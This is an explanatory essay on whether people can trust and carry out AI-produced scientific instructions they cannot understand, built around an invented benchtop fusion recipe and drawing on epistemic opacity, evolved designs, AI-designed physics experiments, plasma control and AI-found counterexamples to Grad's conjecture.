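# Can Machine Instructions for a Scientific Result Be Trusted and Followed When No Human Understands Them?

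## What does it mean to follow instructions that nobody understands?

Artificial intelligence systems already help scientists find results. One of them may eventually produce written instructions that people can carry out to obtain a result, even though no human can understand the theory behind them. Philosophers of science have tools for thinking about such a case, most of them developed for computer simulations and mathematical proofs.

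The fusion recipe is an invented example of such instructions. In it, a machine has produced 400 readable steps for building a benchtop device that runs on deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In a typical step, a technician heats a metal foil to a stated temperature for a stated time. According to the machine's output, the finished device will give off 100 watts of heat from nuclear fusion, about as much as an old-fashioned light bulb. No physicist who reads the steps can see why following them should produce that heat.

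In nuclear fusion, light atomic nuclei merge into a heavier one, and a little of their mass turns into energy. Hydrogen nuclei normally repel each other, so they merge only under extreme conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *What is Nuclear Fusion?*, gives a temperature of over 100 million degrees Celsius for fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. This is the most likely of all fusion reactions to take place, according to the IAEA, so deuterium alone is harder to fuse.

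Fusion on a bench is already possible. Berlinguette, in *The Thunderbird Reactor*, describes a bench-top apparatus at the University of British Columbia that fuses deuterium inside a piece of palladium, and whose reaction rate rises by 15% when an electrochemical cell loads fuel into the metal. But the apparatus works by firing fast deuterium ions at its target, and it consumes far more energy than it produces, as Physics World reported in *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025). The amount of heat in the recipe is surprising because accepted theory offers no way to fuse deuterium nuclei on a bench fast enough to produce it.

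### Four claims in one

Someone who says that the recipe "works" might mean any of four things:

- People or robots can carry out the steps.
- The steps, carried out correctly, produce the promised result. This property is the recipe's *efficacy*.
- Building and running the device is safe.
- The theory from which the machine derived the steps is true.

A recipe can be possible to follow, effective or safe without being all three. Technicians could complete all 400 steps and end up with a cold piece of metal, which would be safe but useless. The recipe could also be effective but impossible to follow, if step 212 called for a foil purer than any supplier can make. A recipe is effective if carrying out its steps correctly would produce the intended result, so it can be effective before anyone is able to follow it.

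Instructions that work can also be unsafe. The IAEA notes that fusing hydrogen nuclei releases high-energy neutrons. If none of the 400 steps dealt with shielding, a device that delivered 100 watts could injure the technicians around it, and the danger would grow with its output.

The recipe can work even if the theory is false. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre and still gave usable predictions of where the planets would appear. Similarly, the machine's theory might be wrong about what happens in the metal but lead to steps that produce fusion there. The recipe could also fail even if the theory is true, because one temperature in step 317 is wrong.

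The second claim is complicated by the fact that the promised result is 100 watts of heat *from fusion*, and whether heat comes from fusion is a question of physics. If it came from a chemical reaction, a person who only wanted a warm room might not mind for a while, but the recipe would lack the promised efficacy. Telling fusion from a chemical reaction requires nuclear measurements as well as a thermometer, so even a user with no interest in the machine's theory has to rely on some physics.

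Physicists have begun to raise the general question about their own field. In *AI's black box problem*, a 2026 feature for *Physics World*, Malone asks what happens if AI produces answers that people "do not – or cannot – fathom". David Sutherland, a theorist at the University of Glasgow, says reproducibility matters more to him than interpretability. Admir Greljo, a particle theorist at Basel, sees no fundamental reason why fully autonomous science could not eventually emerge. He argues that humans could repeat the machine's calculations and test its predictions.

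These answers only partly help with the fusion recipe. If ten laboratories built the device and each measured 100 watts of heat from fusion, they would show that people can carry out the steps and provide strong evidence that the recipe works. They would learn much less about the theory, and all ten would miss a harm that takes five years to appear. Repeating the calculations is a good check when people can do it, but it is doubtful that they could for the fusion recipe. Malone reports that particle physicists often build their own machine-learning tools and share them openly, and that large committees review their results. A recipe from somebody else's closed system has none of these safeguards.

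### Epistemic opacity

The usual name for the underlying problem, *epistemic opacity*, comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. In a 2004 book, he called the link between a simulation's initial and final states opaque because most of the steps "are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart 2021). *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) gives a general definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether and why the output is right. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

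The weaker form of opacity is common, and people can often overcome it through study. Essential opacity is more serious, but it isn't rare either. Humphreys holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. People still use the results of such computations, as when they consult weather forecasts.

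The definition applies to two processes involved in the fusion recipe. One is the machine's computation that produced the 400 steps, and the other is whatever happens in the metal and deuterium once the device is running. A technician may memorize every instruction and still know almost nothing of what matters in either process.

It is unclear what counts as a "relevant element," and Beisbart presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If the elements of a simulation are large, such as the complete state of the model at a given moment, there are few enough for a scientist to know how each came out, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are tiny, such as single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each is relevant. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed repairing the definition by calling a process opaque if nobody can check by hand that it is correct.

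Beisbart finds this too narrow. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who has checked every computation in a simulation but may still not grasp how the steps fit together, or be able to say what would have happened if one had gone differently. A British climate model, HadCM3, predicted that the global average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can know the model's equations and starting conditions and still find it extremely hard to work out how that figure would change if the model treated clouds differently. Beisbart therefore calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

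Susan's predicament matters in practice to anyone standing next to the fusion device. A complete check of the machine's reasoning might establish that the recipe works as written, but it would not show what happens if the foil, which varies in thickness, is a tenth thicker than specified. Time matters too, and Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, characterises opacity as an inability to follow the steps from input to output "in a timely manner". An explanation that takes physicists thirty years to work out does not help somebody who must decide this year whether to build the device.

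Humphreys later extended the idea to neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers. Ratti (2026) describes this extension, called *representational opacity*, in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. In an ordinary scientific model, most parts stand for something, such as temperature or pressure. In a neural network, many units together encode one feature, each unit helps encode many features, and the features need not match any human concept. Alvarado and Humphreys (2017), in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, asked whether some of these representations are permanently unknowable.

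Ratti replies that such opacity is a problem for some goals and not for others. In cancer genomics, biologists cannot use a large machine-learning model to explain how a tumour develops, because they cannot match its parts to genes and processes in the cell. They can still use it to sort tumours into classes and compare the classes with clinical and laboratory measures. This reply applies only partly to the recipe. Someone who wants heat can measure it, but safety also depends on how the device behaves when nobody is measuring. Ratti's account of "shortcuts" gives a reason for caution. A network can score well at spotting cancer in medical images by picking up non-medical information in them, and that accuracy may not carry over to images from another hospital.

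People can sometimes understand a machine's answer without understanding how the machine found it. A chess program built on a neural network may find a forced mate in two moves. Nobody can say how its millions of numbers led to the first move, but a club player can go through every reply and see why it wins. Conversely, a simple program can produce results that are hard to understand. In John Conway's Game of Life, whether each square of a grid is alive or dead at the next step depends on how many of its neighbours are alive now. A child can learn the rules, and the program that applies them is short and open to anyone. Yet Beisbart counts simulations of this kind as opaque, because people find it very hard to understand how their outcomes arise.

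For the fusion recipe, not understanding the answer is a more serious problem than not understanding the machine. If the machine supplied a page of ordinary physics that explained the heat, physicists could judge that explanation on its merits, and how the machine produced it would hardly matter. Without such an explanation, even a perfect understanding of the machine would not help much.

### Why a theory may be beyond people

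*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* points out, in discussing policy, that what can be done about opacity depends on its source. The theory behind the fusion recipe could be inaccessible for four different reasons, and several may apply at once.

The argument may simply be too long. Under the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that checked more than 1,000 configurations, and the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called the proof unsurveyable because mathematicians could not check it by hand. The argument for the fusion recipe might likewise run to ten million lines, each of which a student could follow. People could divide the lines among themselves, or have a simple and well-tested program check them all. Either method would show that the argument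 is correct, but everyone would still be in Susan's position until somebody found a shorter version.

It may be impossible to shorten the full explanation. Humphreys describes simulations in which many simple simulated individuals interact and large patterns emerge that nobody can derive from the rules without running the program. If the heat in the device arises like that, the full explanation is the whole course of events in the metal. Scientists could then find only a partial remedy. They can look for coarser descriptions, as they do when they describe water by its temperature and turbulence rather than its individual molecules. They can also vary the recipe and record what changes. The result would be rules of thumb that hold within a tested range, which much of engineering already relies on.

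It is hard to know that one is in this situation, because a theory that looks incompressible may turn out to be compressible with better mathematics. In a precise version of the problem, an explanation is a computer program that reproduces the data, and mathematicians have proved that no general method finds the shortest one. Humphreys grants that if exact solutions became available for equations that now need simulation, the link between model and application would no longer be opaque.

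A theory can also be short and still rest on concepts that humans lack. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, observe that deep networks sometimes appear to learn such concepts, and that people will generally need them translated before they can use them. Translation may fail, because even when researchers find out which features of the world a network tracks, those features may look arbitrary to people. Sometimes it is unclear whether a network's internal variables carry information about the source of the data or are mere artefacts, in which case there is nothing to translate. But people can learn new concepts. Nobody in 1700 had the concept of entropy, and physics students now learn it in a term. How much teaching can help depends on whether the missing concepts are merely new to people or beyond what a human mind can hold, which nobody knows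 yet.

Finally, the machine may have a short explanation in familiar terms but give only the steps, because its owner wants to protect a trade secret or because its training rewarded recipes and never explanations. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on opacity in machine learning treats deliberate secrecy as a separate kind of opacity. Possible remedies are laws or contracts that compel disclosure, different training, or direct inspection of the machine's internals. Of the four causes, this is the easiest to cure in principle, but also the easiest to mistake for another, since an owner with something to hide can always claim that the theory is too hard for people. Someone who has only the 400 steps cannot tell which cause is at work. If the machine's output includes the statement that humans lack the necessary concepts, that statement needs checking as much as the promise of 100 watts does.

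## Have people already relied on designs and procedures they could not explain?

Engineers have flown an antenna whose shape was found by a computer search, and doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it works. In some cases, people knew the physics but couldn't say why the design took the form it did, because a program had tried thousands of candidates and kept the best, while in others nobody knew the mechanism at all. The cases also differ in how people confirmed that the design or procedure worked and in whether an explanation came later.

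### Circuits and antennas from artificial evolution

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, reported that a computer program, with no human designer, had produced an electronic circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. Thompson used a chip whose internal wiring a computer can change, and gave the program a ten-by-ten corner of it. The program started with 50 random wirings, loaded each onto the chip, scored how well it separated the tones, and made the next 50 by combining and randomly changing the better ones. After several thousand generations, it had a circuit that could tell the tones apart without a clock, the part an engineer would normally use to time a signal.

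Thompson had the complete wiring diagram but could not say how the circuit worked. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them at a fixed value. This was probably because the program tested every candidate on a physical chip, so its designs could rely on any physical effect that helped, including stray electrical influences between neighbouring cells. Such effects vary within a chip and between chips. The same wiring did worse elsewhere on the same chip, and it worked only over a range of about ten degrees Celsius. Thompson and Paul Layzell later explained much of the circuit's behaviour, though not all of it.

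Anyone could test the circuit by playing the tones and reading the output, but this confirmed only that it worked on that chip at that temperature. The fusion recipe could have the same weakness. A device that gives 100 watts in one laboratory might depend on an impurity in that laboratory's foil that isn't recorded in any of the 400 steps.

In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites for its Space Technology 5 mission, carrying an evolved antenna that looks like a badly bent paper clip. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden had described each candidate antenna as a short list of building instructions, such as "extend the wire" and "bend it", and used a program to evolve the lists. When a change of orbit altered the requirements, they evolved a replacement in about a month.

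No engineer could give a reason for each bend in the antenna, but the equations that predict the radio waves from a bent wire are more than a century old and well established. The team computed each candidate's radiation pattern, built prototypes of the best, and measured them in a chamber that absorbs radio echoes. The antennas then worked in orbit. Since engineers can calculate the field of any bent wire, the team hardly needed a separate explanation of this one. The antenna's shape and material included everything relevant to how it worked, unlike the diagram of Thompson's circuit, which left out effects the circuit relied on.

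### Experiments that a program designed

Physicists have used similar searches to design whole experiments. When Mario Krenn was a student in Vienna, he and his colleagues could not work out how to arrange lasers, crystals and mirrors to produce a certain quantum effect. According to stol.it's *Künstliche Intelligenz schlägt neue Physik-Experimente vor*, he described the available parts mathematically and spent a few hours writing a program that tried out combinations. By the next morning, the program had found an arrangement that met the criteria.

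One of the program's later solutions puzzled Krenn in early 2016. The setup appeared to entangle more photons than its parts should have allowed, and he at first suspected a bug, as he recalls in Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*. (Entangled particles have linked properties that cannot be described separately for each particle.) Krenn could still check the solution because the rules of quantum optics were not in doubt and he could calculate what the setup would do.

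In 2017, Krenn and colleagues explained the result by a principle they named *entanglement by path identity*. Certain crystals occasionally turn one photon of laser light into a pair. If two such crystals are placed so that their outgoing paths coincide exactly, it is impossible to tell from a detected pair which crystal made it. In quantum theory, the pair's state is then a combination of both possibilities, and it is entangled if the crystals would have produced pairs with different properties. A simpler experiment from the early 1990s had already used overlapping paths. Once Krenn's group recognised the principle, they could design further experiments without the program, and other groups have since observed the effect with four photons in the laboratory. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, cites the work as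 an example of experiments that people first dismissed as impossible and later validated.

The same approach has produced designs for much larger instruments. The LIGO observatory in the United States detects gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time, by comparing laser light that has travelled along two arms, each four kilometres long. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for better layouts. Ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts, far too many to try one at a time, so the researchers built a template, a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with up to 187 adjustable numbers in its smallest version. A mirror that lets all light through has the same effect as no mirror, so the program could move gradually from one layout to another by adjusting the numbers.

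The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time and produced 50 designs that beat the comparison detector in simulation. (The breakdown by purpose adds up to 59, the number also given in a caption in the paper.) The comparison detector was Voyager, a planned successor to the present detectors. Krenn and colleagues tuned it separately for each purpose, so a new design needed a better layout, not just better settings, to beat it. The best all-purpose design was up to 4.2 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager, and the best design for studying the aftermath of neutron star collisions was up to 5.3 times as sensitive.

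Nobody has built any of these detectors, so the evidence for them is only as reliable as the simulation, and the search exposed weaknesses in it. The simulator scored each design at 100 frequencies. With fewer, the program returned designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly the scored frequencies and useless in between. Krenn and colleagues also simplified their favourite designs and calculated the noise from heat in the mirror coatings, which the main search had ignored. This noise was unacceptably high in designs with very short light paths, so they raised the minimum path length from ten centimetres to five metres and ran the optimisation again. People who understood the physics noticed both faults. The phrase "doing a lot of baby-sitting", from Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, seems to describe their part in such work fairly.

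After the search, Krenn and colleagues worked out how three of the designs function. They removed one optical part at a time, kept the change if sensitivity barely fell, and studied what remained. The design for observing supernovae contains a small cavity with mirrors that weigh only ten grams, light enough for the laser to move. To test whether this mattered, Krenn and colleagues made the simulated mirrors infinitely heavy, so that the laser could not move them. With movable mirrors, the signal was about a thousand times stronger, while the noise rose only a little. They recognised the mechanism as a new form of the *optical spring*, a known effect in which light pressure acts on a mirror like a spring. Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* therefore overstates the case when its summary claims that nobody understands why the machine's solution works. For the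 neutron-star design, however, Krenn and colleagues accepted half the sensitivity to get a simpler version that was easier to understand.

*Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence*, a review by Klimesch and colleagues published in *Nature* in September 2026, covers this line of research in quantum optics, particle detectors, neutrino antennas and gravitational-wave detectors. According to Techno-Science's *AI now designs unexpected physics experiments*, the machine's designs equalled or beat those of specialists in several of the studies, and physicists later built some of these designs. Krenn told stol.it that he can sometimes see quickly why a design is better, but at other times he can calculate that it is better and cannot really put the reason into words.

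He also stressed that people still have to define the goal and the side conditions precisely, such as a limit on cost or the maximum energy that a device can absorb without exploding. The energy limit is relevant to the fusion recipe because whoever asked the machine for 100 watts may not have specified any other conditions.

Krenn's difficulty comes partly from the form of a program's answer, and that form can change. In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024), a language model writes computer code that generates a family of setups instead of one. A physicist can read the code to see what the setups have in common. Gragera Garcés (2026), in *Meta-design*, reports that the model's setups produced the desired quantum states, in some cases through previously unknown constructions.

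### Chess endings

In chess, people can be certain of an answer and still not understand it. An *endgame tablebase* is a complete list of the positions that can arise with a few given pieces, with the result of each under perfect play. Programs construct it backwards from the end of the game:

1. The program lists every legal position with those pieces and marks each checkmate as lost for the player whose king is trapped.
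2. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every available move leads to one that the opponent wins.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The positions that remain are draws.

A capture leads to a list with fewer pieces, which the program has already completed.

In 2006 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval used this method on the endgame of king, queen and knight against king, rook, bishop and knight. They found a position in which one side can force a win but needs 517 moves just to reach a simpler winning ending. Nobody can give a reason for most moves in such a sequence, except that each brings the end one step closer. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of an earlier, shorter example that a grandmaster understands it no better than someone who learned the game yesterday.

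The moves are still reliable, because the rules of chess are exact and the list leaves no position out. This depends on the program being correct, but someone else can write a second program and compare the results. Some proofs and exact solutions found with AI can be checked about as rigorously. Nobody can check the fusion recipe this way, because physicists have no complete list of the states that a piece of metal full of deuterium can pass through, and no way to compute exactly how one leads to the next.

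People now understand some of the shorter endings. Players had long believed that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops from a certain defensive position. In the 1980s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, used a tablebase to show that the bishops win, though they may need as many as 66 moves. The grandmaster John Nunn later drew practical rules for human players from tables of this size. Nobody has done the same for the wins that take 500 moves, and perhaps they contain no rules short enough for a person to use. Researchers have also tried to teach grandmasters concepts taken directly from a chess program.

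### Controlling fusion plasmas

Machines have already helped with fusion research, mostly by choosing settings for reactors that people designed. Fusion fuel at working temperature is a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. Magnetic fields hold the plasma away from the reactor walls. Physicists know the basic equations but often cannot predict what a particular plasma will do next.

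In 2017 Google and the fusion company TAE, then called Tri Alpha Energy, described an "Optometrist Algorithm" for TAE's experimental machine C-2U. The algorithm proposed a random change to the machine's settings, and the operators ran the experiment. An expert then chose between the outcome and the previous best, much as a patient tells an optometrist which of two lenses is better. TAE left this choice to a person because no single number measured both the quality of the plasma and the risk to the equipment.

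The procedure led the team to an unexpected state in which the plasma lost energy less than half as fast and grew hotter. Their measurements confirmed the improvement, but the algorithm gave no reason for it, so any explanation had to come from the physicists. The team also reported "net heating", meaning that the heating beams put more energy into the plasma than the plasma lost, but C-2U did not generate more energy than it used.

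In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, went further. Working with the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, it trained a neural network to directly control the 19 magnetic coils of a *tokamak*, a doughnut-shaped fusion machine. The network practised in a simulator, where an attempt ended if the plasma or the coils left their permitted range. On the real machine, it held plasmas in several shapes and briefly kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. Nobody could tell from the network's internal numbers why it adjusted the coils as it did. But the physicists knew how magnetic fields shape a plasma, and they could check the shape with their instruments within moments.

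Researchers at Princeton have since built a general framework for such programs, called PACMAN, and used it on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga, Butt and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, describe five experiments with it:

- A network trained in a simulator set the heating power by itself, within fixed limits.
- A model estimated the probability of a tearing mode, an instability that disrupts the magnetic field. When the estimate passed 10%, one microwave source turned to the region where the instability would form. At 20% a second source followed.
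- A model estimated the probability of a sudden burst from the plasma's edge.
- A detector recognised waves that fast particles excite in the plasma, and a simple formula adjusted the heating beams in response.
- A controller steered the plasma's density and rotation towards target values at 33 points.

The model for edge bursts comes closest to the fusion recipe, because neither the physics nor the model's reasoning is well understood. The bursts sometimes occur in plasmas that are normally free of them, and Rothstein and colleagues call them "not yet well understood from a physics perspective". DIII-D had more than a decade of records, so the Princeton researchers trained a model to recognise the conditions that come before a burst. It typically gives about a tenth of a second of warning and takes only a fifth of a millisecond to run. The model only passed its estimate to a separate control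 program, which determined the response.

People placed limits on all five. If a sensor reading looks faulty, a controller that needs it sends no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same piece of equipment, PACMAN blocks both and alerts the operators. A last step keeps any remaining command between a fixed minimum and maximum. Rothstein and colleagues concede that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action, and they suggest adding an automatic sequence that shuts the plasma down safely. They leave most detailed results to separate papers, so their account is better evidence of how people restrained the models than of how well the models performed.

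In a separate project on DIII-D, a program chose microwave heating settings for an unstable high-performance plasma, and its choices stabilised the plasma in four of eight experiments. *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) reports this as a 117% improvement over past experiments with the same configuration. If that figure compares success rates, the earlier rate was about 23%. A method no better than before would then have about a 9% chance of succeeding at least four times in eight, so the result is encouraging but weak. The researchers could collect more evidence by running more experiments, because they had a working tokamak and a plasma whose stability they could measure.

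### Lithium and anaesthetics

Doctors have used treatments without knowing how they worked. In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that he had given lithium salts to ten patients with mania and that all ten improved. He came to lithium through a mistaken suspicion that mania was caused by too much of some substance in the body. To find out whether uric acid played a part, he injected guinea pigs with its lithium salt, chosen because it dissolves easily, and they became strangely quiet. They may simply have had lithium poisoning.

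Ten patients without a comparison group were weak evidence, since mania often subsides by itself. In the 1950s the Danish psychiatrist Mogens Schou and colleagues compared lithium with a placebo, and later trials confirmed that lithium prevents relapses. Biologists have since found several enzymes that lithium inhibits, but they have not established which one accounts for the benefit. Doctors therefore still rely mainly on the trial results.

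The dose of lithium that helps is not far below the dose that poisons, and Cade's first patient died of lithium poisoning in 1950. To treat patients safely, doctors now measure the lithium in their blood and adjust the dose. They can do this without knowing how lithium works because they learned from patients who came to harm which quantity to watch. The first people to run the fusion device would not know which quantity to watch, apart from obvious ones such as heat and radiation.

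Doctors have long relied on general anaesthesia without being able to fully explain it. The dentist William Morton demonstrated ether in Boston in 1846, and surgeons adopted it within months because anyone in the room could see that it worked. For much of the twentieth century, many scientists thought that anaesthetics acted by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells, since those that dissolve better in oil are generally stronger. Later experiments pointed to particular proteins instead. Mice with a small change in one such protein, for example, are much less sensitive to some anaesthetics. Scientists now know many of the molecular targets, but they still disagree about how acting on them causes unconsciousness.

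### How the fusion recipe differs

Nearly all of these successes had a goal that people could state in numbers or recognise on sight, and a test that was either easy to repeat or very strong. Thompson's program could score a circuit in seconds, and a surgeon could see whether the patient had woken up. The C-2U team lacked a single numerical target, so an expert judged each result.

Krenn and colleagues name three conditions under which their kind of search can succeed: an enormous number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. The fusion recipe meets the first and third, since there are countless ways to treat a piece of metal and 100 watts of heat from fusion is a clear objective. But it lacks a reliable simulator. One based on accepted nuclear physics would predict almost no fusion in the device whether the machine had discovered something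 new or made a mistake, so the prediction couldn't show which had happened. The heat might instead follow from accepted physics in some way that everyone has overlooked. A simulation could reveal that in principle, but only if it tracked the metal and the deuterium in far more detail than physicists can manage today.

Trial and error would also be slow. The C-2U team could try new settings every few minutes and use each result to decide whether to keep a change. A laboratory might spend months on the 400 steps and end up with a device that stays cold. Its technicians would not know which step to change, or whether they had carried one out incorrectly.

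The historical cases are also a biased sample. People write about the unexplained treatment that worked and forget hundreds that did not, so lithium's success doesn't show how often such treatments succeed. The detector search gives a better idea of the odds because Krenn and colleagues reported what went wrong. Even with a good simulator and experts in charge, some designs that scored well were useless.

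The largest difference is that accepted theory counts against the fusion recipe. In 1949 doctors could not explain why lithium would calm a manic patient, but they had no reason to rule it out, so Cade needed only to show that his patients improved. Physicists have reason to expect that the fusion device will stay cold, because decades of measurements show how rarely deuterium nuclei fuse at low energies. Anyone who builds the device would need evidence strong enough to outweigh those measurements, or an explanation of why they do not apply inside the metal.

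## Can a result be checked without understanding how it was found?

Finding an answer can take far more work than checking it. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 1,022,117. A person who tries the prime numbers in order, starting with 2, will fail 168 times before finding that 1,009 times 1,013 works. Anyone given the answer can confirm it with one multiplication, without knowing how it was found. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits each almost instantly, but nobody has published a method that would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product within a lifetime.

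Other answers are harder to check. A person who claims that a large number is prime has no factors to show. In 1975 the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt proved that every prime has a short list of other numbers that anyone can use to quickly confirm that it is prime. Pratt's list is a *certificate*, meaning extra information that lets someone check an answer without knowing how it was found.

Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer argued in a 2011 survey that ordinary software should also supply certificates. A *certifying algorithm* returns an answer with a certificate. A separate and much simpler program, the checker, accepts the answer only if the certificate proves it correct for that input.

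A simple example is a program that tries to seat guests at two tables so that no two who have quarrelled share a table. If a seating exists, the program returns it, and the checker confirms that no two guests at the same table have quarrelled. If none exists, the program returns a ring with an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Neighbours in the ring would have to sit at different tables, but the tables can't alternate all the way round a ring with an odd number of guests. The checker only has to count the guests in the ring and look up each quarrel.

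People can use such a program without understanding it, even if it is full of bugs, because the checker will reject a wrong answer. But somebody has to understand why an odd ring rules out a seating, and McConnell and colleagues require this reasoning to be simple. Mehlhorn and Näher had experienced the risk of bugs in the early 1990s, when one of their programs wrongly reported that a network could not be drawn without crossing lines.

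A certificate for the fusion recipe would have to let a physicist confirm the 100 watts without reconstructing the machine's reasoning. Nobody has such a certificate for a device, but mathematicians and physicists recently obtained two very different certificates for a question in fusion theory.

### A counterexample that fits on a page

In a tokamak, the magnetic field is meant to look the same all the way round the ring. In a *stellarator*, the other main design, twisted coils give the field a shape that varies along the ring. In both, physicists want the surfaces of equal pressure to form nested rings, like the layers of a doughnut-shaped onion, with the highest pressure in the middle. For an ideal plasma at rest, one that conducts electricity perfectly, the magnetic field **B** and the pressure p must satisfy two equations:

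∇ · **B** = 0

(∇ × **B**) × **B** = ∇p

The first equation means that magnetic field lines never begin or end. In the second, ∇ × **B** is the electric current in suitable units, so the left side is the force the field exerts on the current. At every point, this force must balance the push from differences in pressure.

In 1967 the physicist Harold Grad conjectured that smooth solutions with varying pressure exist only if they have some symmetry. Mathematicians later made his loose wording exact. *An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group* (2026) quotes a version in which a smooth solution with nested pressure surfaces must have mirror, axial or helical symmetry, provided that the field is nonzero everywhere except perhaps on the central line and that the solution is not an isolated case. The conjecture was a problem for stellarators because their fields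 have none of these symmetries.

One counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture. Landreman (2026), in *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces*, gives two families of them, written out in elementary functions. The simpler family starts from a field **B**₀ that is symmetric about a vertical axis. At distance R from the axis and height z, its three parts are:

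- outward: 2z/R
- upward: 1 − R²
- around the ring: √(1 − (R² − 1)² − 4z²) / R

The expression (**B**₀ · ∇)**B**₀ describes how the field changes along its own direction. Here it equals −(x, y, 4z), so each component is proportional to its own coordinate, which is unusual.

Landreman then chooses a number ε between 0 and 1 and stretches the field by a = √(1 + ε) in the x direction and by b = √(1 − ε) in the y direction. (Since b is less than 1, the second stretch is really a squeeze.) Both the positions and the field arrows change:

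**B**(x, y, z) = A **B**₀(x/a, y/b, z)

Here A multiplies the three components of an arrow by a, b and 1. The ring is now elongated, so the axial symmetry is gone. The new field still satisfies both equations, for the following reasons:

1. In ∇ · **B**, the factor a from the longer arrows cancels the factor 1/a from the stretched positions, and the two factors of b cancel in the same way. The sum was zero before the stretch and remains zero.
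2. The change along the field becomes −(a · x/a, b · y/b, 4z), which is again −(x, y, 4z).
3. That expression equals −∇Q, where Q = (x² + y² + 4z²)/2.
4. A standard identity gives (∇ × **B**) × **B** = (**B** · ∇)**B** − ∇(|**B**|²/2). The right side is therefore −∇(Q + |**B**|²/2). If the pressure is a constant minus Q + |**B**|²/2, the second equation holds exactly.

A reader can check this with a calculator, using ε = 0.6. The central line of the plasma passes through the point (0.8, 0, 0), where the formula gives the field (0, 0.8, 0.6). There Q is 0.32 and |**B**|²/2 is 0.5. An eighth of the way round, the line passes through (0.566, 0.566, 0.3), where the field is (−0.566, 0.566, 0), Q is 0.5 and |**B**|²/2 is 0.32. The sum is 0.82 both times, so the pressure is the same at both points, as it must be along a field line. This calculation checks only two points, but the four steps above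 cover every point.

They do not yet refute the conjecture, because a counterexample also needs pressure surfaces that are nested rings and a field without the symmetries that Grad allowed. Landreman takes a few more pages to show that both conditions hold, by following individual field lines. The central line, for instance, stays at a constant distance from the vertical axis but rises and falls twice each time around, so it does not lie in a plane.

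At the end of the paper, Landreman discloses that the AI model GPT-6 Astra Pro discovered the solutions and helped draft the text, and that he confirmed all the equations by hand. A reader who follows the four steps doesn't need to trust the model or know how it found the stretch.

The solution also turned out to be easy to understand. Along a field line, the x and y coordinates swing back and forth like weights on springs, and z swings at twice their rate. A weight on an ideal spring takes the same time for a wide swing as for a narrow one. Stretching the field only makes some swings wider and others narrower, so their timing doesn't change. The function that describes the symmetric field's pressure surfaces is a special case of one that the physicist L. S. Solov'ev published in 1968. Physicists therefore had the main ingredient for decades without noticing what stretching the field could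 do, and other surprising answers from machines may also be simpler than they seem.

More counterexamples followed within weeks. *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry* (Issan, Citrin and colleagues, 2026) added a parameter that removes a further symmetry from Landreman's solutions. According to TechRadar's *'It's over, AI won'*, AI agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon produced promising candidates within hours, and the researchers then had to check the derivations. *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type* (Enciso, Peñafiel-Tomás and Peralta-Salas, 2026) constructed solutions in which the plasma ring is tied in any chosen knot.

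### A counterexample with a computer-checked proof

Shortly before Landreman's paper, Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor (2026) refuted the conjecture in *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture*, with a proof of more than 130 pages. They began with a known solution for a straight column of plasma whose elliptical cross-section tilts back and forth along its length. They then bent the column into a ring made of N identical pieces. If N is large, each piece is nearly straight, so the known solution is nearly right, and repeated corrections remove the remaining error. Most of the proof shows that these corrections converge to an exact solution.

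The theorem states that such rings exist for every N above some threshold, but it doesn't give the threshold as a number. Readers can't test it by putting values into a short formula, as they can with Landreman's field, so they have to follow the argument or find some other reason to believe it.

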